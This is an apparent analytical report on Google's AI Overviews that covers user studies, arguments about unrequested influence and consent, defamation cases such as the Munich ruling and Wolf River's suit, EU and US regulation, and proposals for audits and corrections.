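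Rival companies' evidence has the same problem. In *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews*, DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, calls its optional AI answers the company's highest-rated search feature, but people who dislike them can turn them off. In the other direction, DuckDuckGo's weekly US installations rose 30% after Google redesigned search around AI in 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's search lead unveils a Bing 'kill switch' for Copilot AI answers*. But DuckDuckGo started from such a low level that even a 30% rise in its whole market share would have brought it to only about 1%.

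The most striking evidence comes from the 295 people whom Agarwal and Sen redirected to AI Mode whenever they searched. Far more of them dropped out than in the other two groups, although anyone who uninstalled the extension early lost a bonus payment. Some installed other extensions that add "udm=14" to each search, which forces Google to show plain web links. (Corbett's Chrome shortcut uses the same code.)

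Those who stayed for the full two weeks rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at between 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.0 or 4.1 in the other groups. The average for everyone assigned to AI Mode would probably have been lower. If, for example, 30% had left and would have given a rating of 2, an average of 2.9 among the rest would fall to

0.7 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 2 ≈ 2.6

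This shows that many people disliked having AI Mode forced on them, but it is weak evidence about people who stay with ordinary Google. AI Mode replaces the whole results page, whereas an overview leaves the links in place. The change was sudden, and some people might have got used to it. The participants were also active desktop users who had just installed one browser extension, so they were more able than most to install another.

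Staying with a default is no better evidence of approval. People may stay because they like overviews, because they don't know about the Web filter, or because they don't want to spend ten minutes in Chrome's settings to fix a minor annoyance. When the extension hid overviews from another group, they were as satisfied as people who still had overviews, and hardly any of them noticed a change. Most people therefore don't seem to care strongly either way, so it is hard to claim that Google is overriding a widespread wish or that an off switch would deprive people of something they value.

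### The argument that unrequested influence wrongs people

Someone can be wronged without being harmed. Suppose a friend hands you a pile of restaurant reviews after secretly removing the bad ones. You might enjoy the meal and still have a fair complaint. The argument against unrequested summaries is that they treat readers in a similar way:

1. Summaries change what people believe.
2. People often don't notice this influence.
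3. They didn't agree to it.
4. It bypasses or weakens their own judgement.
5. Influencing people in this way wrongs them, even if the result is harmless.

One-sided summaries did shift attitudes slightly in experiments, at least for a few minutes. The evidence for ordinary summaries is much thinner.

About one in five participants in the main experiment were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. Google labels its overviews, so a careful reader can find out, but omissions are harder to spot. A reader who knows that AI wrote the text still can't tell that it left out the risk of stomach bleeding. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They count influence as hidden if its target couldn't easily become aware of it, which fits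 a missing warning better than an overlooked label.

Google could reply that people agree to overviews by continuing to use Google. David Hume answered a similar claim about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a citizen who stays in a country to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. An adult with a laptop can switch to DuckDuckGo in a minute, so their continued use of Google is much closer to consent. A student whose school supplies the computer and chooses the software is more like Hume's passenger. Neither has agreed to the overviews if they don't know an AI writes them.

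The claim about judgement is the most contested. Pattison and colleagues argue that overviews drop words such as "might" and "may", and that readers who simply accept the overviews will get worse at judging sources and reconciling conflicting evidence, but they don't measure any such loss. A summary that gives reasons and links to its sources also gives readers something to judge. Overviews make people less likely to open other pages, but deciding that you have read enough also takes judgement. The claim is most convincing for one-sided answers, because readers can't weigh risks they haven't been told about.

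Intention may also matter. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trying to lead someone away from the beliefs, desires or feelings that the manipulator thinks they ought to have. If he is right, a company that sincerely tries to give correct answers isn't manipulating anyone, even when the answers are wrong, but someone who plants a false page for the overview to repeat is manipulating readers. Google might still wrong its readers by being careless about accuracy, but that complaint doesn't depend on whether they consented.

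### Newspapers, scrolling and better-informed readers

People don't consent to how a newspaper is edited either, but they usually choose their newspaper and know roughly where it stands. Search ranking is harder for critics of AI overviews to distinguish. Nobody agreed to it, and in the ranking experiments, slanted results changed how people said they would vote, though few noticed the slant. If unnoticed influence without consent were always wrong, Google would have been wronging people with ordinary links for decades. A critic could accept that, but the complaint would then not be specific to AI. A better argument is that a ranked list keeps each author's words separate, so readers can compare them, while an overview merges them. This advantage is limited, though, because most people open one page or none.

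Common Sense Media's *Google Search* acknowledges that people can also scroll past an overview. That is a reasonable answer for an adult who recognises overviews and dislikes them, but less so for someone who doesn't know which text to skip. The overview also usually sits where people look first, and it is hard to look at a short sentence in large type without reading it.

A more serious objection is that accurate summaries make people more autonomous. Someone who quickly learns that daily ibuprofen can damage the kidneys is better able to make her own decision about her knee. People also have to rely on others, since hardly anyone can work out the pharmacology alone. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that believing something on another's authority is compatible with autonomy if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by trusting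 them than by working it out yourself.

This objection shows that autonomy doesn't require people to do all their own research, but it justifies trusting a doctor more clearly than trusting an overview. A patient can learn over the years whether a doctor gives good advice, whereas a searcher may never learn which overviews were wrong. In the trial with deliberately wrong overviews, people who saw them did much worse than people who saw only links, but were about as confident. Summaries therefore support autonomy only if they are usually accurate and readers have some way to tell when they aren't.

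### What is different about search summaries

Google, which has about 90% of the search market, shows AI Overviews to billions of people. A slanted newspaper competes with other newspapers, but no other search engine has an audience comparable to Google's. If it is wrong to influence readers in this way, doing so at this scale is a greater wrong, but scale alone can't make acceptable influence wrong.

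Overviews also show readers one system's wording where they used to see that of many authors. Pattison and colleagues describe this as replacing a "visible marketplace of links" with a single verdict. That verdict has no named author. Someone who reads a health columnist can learn that she exaggerates and discount what she writes, and the columnist has a reputation to lose. With an overview, readers can judge only Google as a whole, which answers questions about everything from kidneys to football.

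The most troubling difference is that people can mistake an overview for a neutral report of what the web contains. Its layout encourages this mistake. *Google's AI Search is failing kids* (Fowler, 2026) reports that 29% of the 2,100 citations Common Sense Media checked were to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post, but Google presented them in the same format as peer-reviewed research. When researchers repeated the same history question, the overview's answer changed materially 43% of the time. Someone who searches once sees one confident answer, with no sign that the next person may get a different one.

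### Notice, opt-out, opt-in and a right to contest

| Approach | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Readers who see it and know how to respond | May reduce trust in correct answers |
| Opt-out | People who object and can find the setting | Leaves unaware readers exposed |
| Opt-in | Everyone, including people who don't recognise AI text | Some people miss answers that would help them |
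| Right to contest | Later readers, and people whom an answer describes | Staff time, and complaints made in bad faith |

Google already warns, in what Fowler calls "tiny type", that AI can make mistakes. A larger warning would be easy to add, but the experiments on labels suggest that it might make people doubt true statements as well as false ones without making arguments any less persuasive. A notice such as "this answer leaves out side effects" would be more informative, but software that could reliably write it could usually add the side effects instead.

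A lasting opt-out would satisfy people who already know they don't want summaries. Microsoft and DuckDuckGo both offer one, so it can't be very hard to build. But many people keep the default setting, and someone who doesn't realise that AI wrote the answer won't look for a way to turn it off. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend defaults, arguing that some default is usually unavoidable and that people remain free if they can easily opt out. Google's overviews don't clearly meet that standard, because the easy way to avoid them has to be repeated at every search and the lasting way involves pasting in code.

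Opt-in would protect people who don't know what they are seeing. The drawback is that people who would benefit from summaries might never turn them on. The experiment that hid overviews suggests that few would miss them, but it measured satisfaction, not whether people ended up with correct beliefs. A "show AI summary" button on each results page would reduce this problem, because people could decide when they had a question in mind. Fowler recommends that Google turn off AI answers by default for children and school accounts, and let parents and schools decide whether to turn them on. This is a sensible place to start, since children are less able to judge the answers and have less freedom to use another search engine. But Google's offer to schools in November shows that opt-in means little if people who refuse also lose the search engine. Google also asks the school for consent, not the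 student.

A right to contest an AI answer would help when the answer is wrong, whether or not the reader chose to see it. Readers can already click a thumbs-down icon, choose "Report a problem" and add details. Google says this feedback helps it improve overviews, but it doesn't mention a reply, correction or appeal in its instructions. Pattison and colleagues give the example of an overview that misstates a park's rules, an error nobody has a ready way to correct. A stronger right would require Google to review the answer and tell the person who contested it what it had decided. This would mostly help later readers, because someone who has already read the false answer may never discover the mistake.

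Reviewing complaints would also take a lot of work. The assumptions behind the estimate of hourly errors imply that Google produces almost 7 billion overviews a day. One complaint per million overviews would mean nearly 7,000 complaints a day. Some would come from companies trying to remove accurate but unflattering answers, so Google couldn't delete every answer people complained about.

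## Who is answerable when a summary misleads?

Whether Google is answerable for a false overview depends largely on whether the law treats the text as Google's own statement or as a display of other people's. In 2026 a German court decided that overviews are Google's own statements, but American courts haven't settled the question. In both countries, people and companies that an overview defames have the strongest claims, while a reader who is merely misled is unlikely to be compensated.

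Suppose a Google AI overview falsely states that an online pharmacy sells counterfeit ibuprofen. If the statement counts as Google's own, the pharmacy can sue Google, much as it could sue a newspaper. If Google is only displaying claims from websites, the pharmacy generally has to pursue the websites. German courts would then expect Google to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation, and American law might never require it to act. The difference matters most when no website made the claim, because the pharmacy would have nobody else to sue.

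### The Munich ruling

This happened to two related publishing companies in Munich. When people typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, two overviews for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Between them, they claimed the shop lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billed people after phone calls that had never happened, and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. They also included advice for customers.

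Munich's regional court found in LG München I (2026) that the overviews had linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and it didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, the search still returned much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. A later version of the overview included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

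Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, and that it had not adopted that information as its own. It said it therefore had to act only once someone showed it an obvious violation, and that the complaints hadn't done so. It also submitted negative customer reviews of the publishers, some about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received. At the hearing, its lawyers said that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly.

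The court rejected this and held Google directly liable. Its first reason was that an overview evaluates the results and rewords them under headings that none of the sources used. Only Google controls the software that does this. The second was that the overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that the court gave the second reason the most weight.

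Google relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which limited its liability for ordinary search results (2018) and for autocomplete suggestions (2013). The 2018 decision was based partly on the reasoning that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't check every page it lists. The Munich judges replied that people can search without overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. They said an overview differs from autocomplete because it answers a question instead of only suggesting one.

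The judges accepted that readers could check the links, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The clicking experiments support the judges' view of how people read, since most searches that return an overview end without the user visiting any page.

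The court also considered Google's freedom of expression but gave it little weight, because the statements rested on false facts and were generated by software, so they didn't express anyone's convictions. It was also concerned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for statements those websites had never published.

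The court ordered Google to stop making eight claims about the first company and seven about the second. For each breach, Google could be fined up to €250,000 or its managers detained for up to six months. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The judges refused to ban two other claims. One was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The publishers hadn't shown that this was false, and it wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other claim did not appear in either overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

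According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), Google said that it would appeal and that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which stops the statements but awards no damages.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. The judgment leaves two important questions open. The judges suggested that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained. They also had stronger grounds for holding Google liable for claims it had added than for claims it had copied accurately. If a website had falsely accused the publishers of fraud and the overview had repeated the accusation, only the first of the court's two main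 reasons would have applied.

Such rulings might lead Google to stop summarising criticism of companies, including accurate warnings about fraud. Someone checking a suspicious shop would then lose a quick answer. But they would still see the links, and the order doesn't prevent Google from listing the negative reviews.

Complaints can fail even if overviews are treated as Google's own content. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* describes a Berlin ruling that AI search results about cheaper perfume imitations did not infringe trademarks. The unfair-competition claims failed too, because the parties weren't competitors.

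### Defamation suits in the United States

American law gives online companies more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website or search engine as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But the statute counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so the dispute is about whether Google helps create an AI overview.

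Google's most useful precedent is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found an extract that joined it to a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from an unrelated court case. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google, which had only trimmed and displayed text from another website. Google could argue that an AI overview does the same thing with more sources.

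The Section 230 argument is weaker when the overview contains a sentence that no source supports. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), which wasn't about AI, Snap, Verizon and Apple invoked Section 230 because another man had created all of the content at issue. Google can hardly say the same about a claim that appears on no website. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said they don't think it covers AI-generated text. Courts may end up protecting accurate paraphrases but not invented claims, and many cases would then depend on whether the overview matches its sources.

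The best-known American suit over an AI overview comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and alleges that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a suit by the attorney general.

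The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who raised the allegations on 5 March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive told the customer they were false. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of Google, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

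If these allegations are true, they are some of the clearest evidence that an unrequested summary changed what people believed and did. Even a direct denial from the company didn't undo the effect. But the customer may have had other reasons to cancel, and no court has yet tested the figures.

Google wanted to move the case to federal court but filed its request 87 days after receiving a letter that stated the damages, missing the 30-day deadline. In January 2026 a federal judge therefore sent the case back to Minnesota state court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than earlier suits because Wolf River seems to have evidence of financial loss and doesn't appear to be a public figure.

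Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is hard to apply to an overview, because no employee wrote or read it. In another suit over an AI Overview, a man in Illinois says the overview falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for several murders. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Google had asked the court to dismiss the case.

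The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a case about chatbots. He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026, so both sides can now gather evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

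The ruling gives little indication of whether Starbuck will win, because at this stage the judge had to accept his allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. One allegation is that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck couldn't claim the AI routinely generates falsehoods and then rely on that statement. Adams held that the statement might be true, and left the question for later.

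The allegation most relevant to future cases is that Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If he can show that the responsible employees knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, he may prove actual malice even though no human wrote the statements. A complaint could therefore matter as much in an American case as it did in Munich, but for a different reason. The Munich publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, because they wanted an order to stop the statements, not compensation.

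Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. That court considered whether the person who received the false statement had believed it and whether the chatbot had displayed warnings about errors. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. She didn't rule on Section 230, because the company had based its motion on other arguments. Google had also accepted, for the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

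### The misled reader

Defamation law protects the person or company that a false statement describes. The customer who cancelled the solar contract because of a false statement may have lost years of cheaper electricity, but only Wolf River can sue for defamation. If an overview states that daily ibuprofen is safe for everyone, it defames nobody, so a reader whose kidneys are damaged by following it would need another kind of claim.

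A misled reader might sue for negligence. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's false statement, but Moffatt was a customer asking about the airline's own fares. Someone reading an overview usually hasn't bought anything from Google, and courts are reluctant to make publishers responsible for everyone who relies on general information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting a mushroom encyclopaedia and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

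But the publisher in that case had neither written nor edited the book. If a court followed the Munich reasoning and treated an overview as Google's own statement, Google would be more like the author than the publisher. The reader would still have to show that Google owed them a duty of care and had been careless.

Another possibility is product liability, which doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. The court in the mushroom case rejected this too, because it didn't consider the ideas in a book to be a product. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

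A new EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But its preamble excludes information and the content of digital files, so Google could argue that a wrong overview is bad information, not defective software. A reader could reply that the design was defective, for example because it hid the warning about stomach bleeding behind a "Show more" button. An American judge drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), allowing product claims about the design of a chatbot app but not about the ideas it expressed. The directive covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses such as those from a bad investment.

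Consumer law doesn't fit these cases well either. It mostly prohibits businesses from misleading people about what they are selling, and an overview about ibuprofen isn't an advertisement for Google. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission might act if Google exaggerated how accurate its overviews were, but individuals can't sue under the commission's main statute.

Even with a suitable law, few readers could prove their case. They would have to show what the overview contained when they read it, although the same search may return different text an hour later. They would also have to show that they relied on it and that it caused the harm. Aral and colleagues recommend keeping a screenshot when an AI answer influences an important decision. A screenshot would help in court, but hardly anyone will take one before learning that the answer was wrong.

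### What regulators require

Regulation matters more for individual readers than for the people an overview defames, because readers' own legal claims are so weak. The EU's Digital Services Act covers Google Search as a "very large online search engine". Google must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to things like elections and public health, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine Google up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were dealing with false AI-generated information in their search engines.

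The act protects readers as a group. People can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of its duties, but one wrong answer isn't a breach if Google has assessed and managed the risk reasonably. The act also shields companies from some liability for other people's content that they store or transmit. LG München I held that Google couldn't use this protection for overviews because it was doing more than hosting.

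From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add these marks. The act will change little for readers of overviews, since Google already labels them and people don't see the machine-readable marks. It could make more difference to machine-written articles, because anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

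The AI Act didn't help the Munich publishers. The court noted that the Act gives people in their position only the right to complain to a regulator, in addition to any rights they have under other laws.

American disclosure rules vary by state. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. California's AI Transparency Act makes large AI providers offer tools for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text. A new California customer-service law will help people who get automated replies from companies. None of these laws requires a search summary to be accurate.

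In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has focused on Google's power over other businesses. It gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which lets the CMA impose rules on how the company runs its search engine. The requirement in force since June 2026 concerns publishers, though its rule on clear and accurate attribution should also help readers check claims. The CMA has also proposed screens that ask people to choose a search engine, which would make it easier to leave Google.

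| Rules | Main duty | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation and similar laws | Stop or pay for false statements | People and companies described |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks | Readers as a group |
| EU AI Act | Disclose and mark AI content | Readers, but not against errors |
| US state disclosure laws | Reveal some uses of AI | Mostly customers and chatbot users |
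| UK publisher requirement | Attribute content properly | Publishers, and readers who check sources |

### Publishers' opt-outs

Publishers complain that Google uses their work to write answers that replace visits to their websites. In the US, they have so far had little success with competition law. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, argued that Google was abusing its power over search, but Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that the judge found the claims rested on an "expectation" of how Google would behave, not on an agreement with it.

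Google has begun to let website owners opt out of its AI search features. Aral and colleagues want publishers to have a simple automated signal that blocks summaries without removing a page from the ordinary results. But Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will restore much traffic. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write the summary from other sources, and people will still see an answer above the newspaper's link. Publishers may also fear that opting out will eventually harm their ranking.

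An opt-out that works for publishers could be bad for readers. If hospitals and careful newspapers withdrew their pages, an overview about daily ibuprofen would have to rely more on the sites that remained, including those of companies that sell painkillers. Agarwal and Sen raise this risk too. Paying publishers would give them a reason to stay, but Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones, and point out that payment doesn't replace the subscribers and reader loyalty that come from visits.

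### Proposals for accountability

Aral and colleagues propose duties for search companies and regulators. Some would mainly help outsiders find out what Google is doing, while others would help readers directly.

Google could publish its rules for when AI overviews appear, or at least how often they appear for each topic and country. If it had already been doing this, outsiders would have known when it started answering Covid questions with AI. Google could object that detailed rules would show people which topics are easiest to manipulate. Aral and colleagues ask only for quarterly rates, which would reveal much less. In the US, even a law requiring Google to report those rates could face a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement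 to report only how often overviews appear would be easier to defend, because Google wouldn't have to take a position on anything controversial.

Claim-level citations would link every significant claim to the passage that supports it. Google would have to check each link before showing the overview, since readers trust citations even when they are broken. This would be a huge task. If Google produces 7 billion overviews a day, and each contains about 13 claims, as in the example about the American football draft, it would have to check

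7 billion × 13 ≈ 90 billion claims a day

Software would have to do this checking, and the models that did it in the accuracy studies made mistakes. Google could reduce the work by reusing results for repeated searches and starting with searches about health, money and voting. Few readers would follow the links, so the main benefit might be that Google would drop claims it couldn't support. The checks still wouldn't catch a false claim that came from the source itself.

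An error log would require Google to test a random sample of the overviews people saw and publish the results. Aral and colleagues also want regulators to demand audited reports that include the number of complaints. The cost would be small for a company of Google's size. To measure an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, Google would need a sample of

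n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

At 15 minutes each, checking them would take about 2,400 hours. Separate figures for 20 topics would take roughly 48,000 hours, or a year's work for fewer than 30 people. Agreeing on what counts as an error would be harder, particularly when an overview leaves something out. A regulator that decided which political answers were wrong could also pressure Google to favour the government. The log could avoid much of this by covering only claims that people can check against an agreed record.

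A correction duty would go further than a right to contest an answer. Google would have to fix a false overview by a deadline and show a notice to anyone who repeated the search, which would reach some of those who had seen the error. In the US this could conflict with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A practical problem is that an overview can repeat the same false claim in different words. The Munich judges upheld their order even though the text had changed, since Google couldn't rule out that its software would produce the claims again. To notify past readers directly, Google would have to record who had seen which overview, which many people might object to more than the error. The most practical version would cover only serious errors about health, money,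 voting and named people.

Researchers also need legal access to results pages. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to request data from very large search engines. Aral and colleagues want companies to offer a safe harbour as well, a promise not to block or sue independent auditors. They had collected results for their own study through SerpApi, a company that Google sued in December 2025. Google has a reasonable interest in stopping commercial scraping, and search records can expose people's private lives. In 2006, reporters identified a woman from supposedly anonymous searches released by the internet company AOL. But auditors who submit their own queries don't need anyone's search history, so Google could give them access without that privacy risk.
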